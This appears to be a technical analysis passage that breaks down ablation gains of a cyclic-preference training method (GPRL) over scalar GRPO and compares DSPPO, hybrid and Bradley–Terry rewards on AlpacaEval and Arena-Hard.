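GPRL changes several things at once, but its ablations allow a rough division of its lead over scalar GRPO. The first step compares the scalar model with a one-block embedding, which scored 44.21% with the 8B preference model. A single block can already represent a cycle. The controller has no effect in this case, because one block always accounts for all the variation. Subtracting the separate effects of block scaling and the controller from the gain with three blocks leaves an estimate for the extra blocks themselves:

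| Change | 2B preference model | 8B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| One-block embedding instead of a scalar | 0.05 | 2.29 |
| Two more blocks | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| Separate scaling of the blocks | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Drift controller | 3.95 | 3.67 |
| Total lead, in points | 11.21 | 14.59 |

This assumes the effects are additive, which no experiment has tested. On these figures, scaling and the controller account for more than half of the lead. The gains from the first two changes could include a benefit from representing cycles, but they also include the effect of any other improvement in the preference model. With the 2B model, the first step that makes cycles possible added almost nothing.

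The largest category gains were in coding on MT-Bench and in mathematics and data on WildBench. Umer and colleagues attribute them to a richer reward signal in online training. Answers in these categories are often either right or wrong, so cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain the gains.

DSPPO provides another test of the reward's contribution, because its first round uses only the hybrid's reward. After that round, the policy trained with the 2B preference model had a length-controlled win rate of 40.33% on AlpacaEval, compared with 39.72% for the full hybrid with SPPO and 37.35% for Bradley–Terry. On Arena-Hard, DSPPO scored 36.7%, the full hybrid 39.3% and Bradley–Terry 32.9%. The reward alone therefore produced all of the hybrid's early lead over Bradley–Terry on AlpacaEval and more than half of it on Arena-Hard.

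DSPPO also doubles the weight of the reward in that round, which may have helped. With the 8B preference model, using the reward alone scored one point higher than Bradley–Terry on AlpacaEval and 0.8 points lower on Arena-Hard.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect cycles to have a limited effect in short runs. GPO gives each response its average log-odds score against the group, and the circulation cancels in that average, as it does when a joint ranker's scores are summed. Cycles affect training only as the policy starts to write different responses, which changes the averages.

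A developer can measure the effect of updating the opponents by training two policies with the same embedding model, number of opponents and penalty. The embedding model scores one policy's responses against a fixed set of responses from the starting model, and the other's against that policy's current group. If the second policy is no better, updating the opponents brought no benefit, and a scalar reward would have been enough for that run.

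AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with one fixed opponent, so a policy closer to the von Neumann winner could score lower on both. Comparing the trained policies directly with one another, and with new policies trained to beat them, would test what the cyclic models are designed to achieve.
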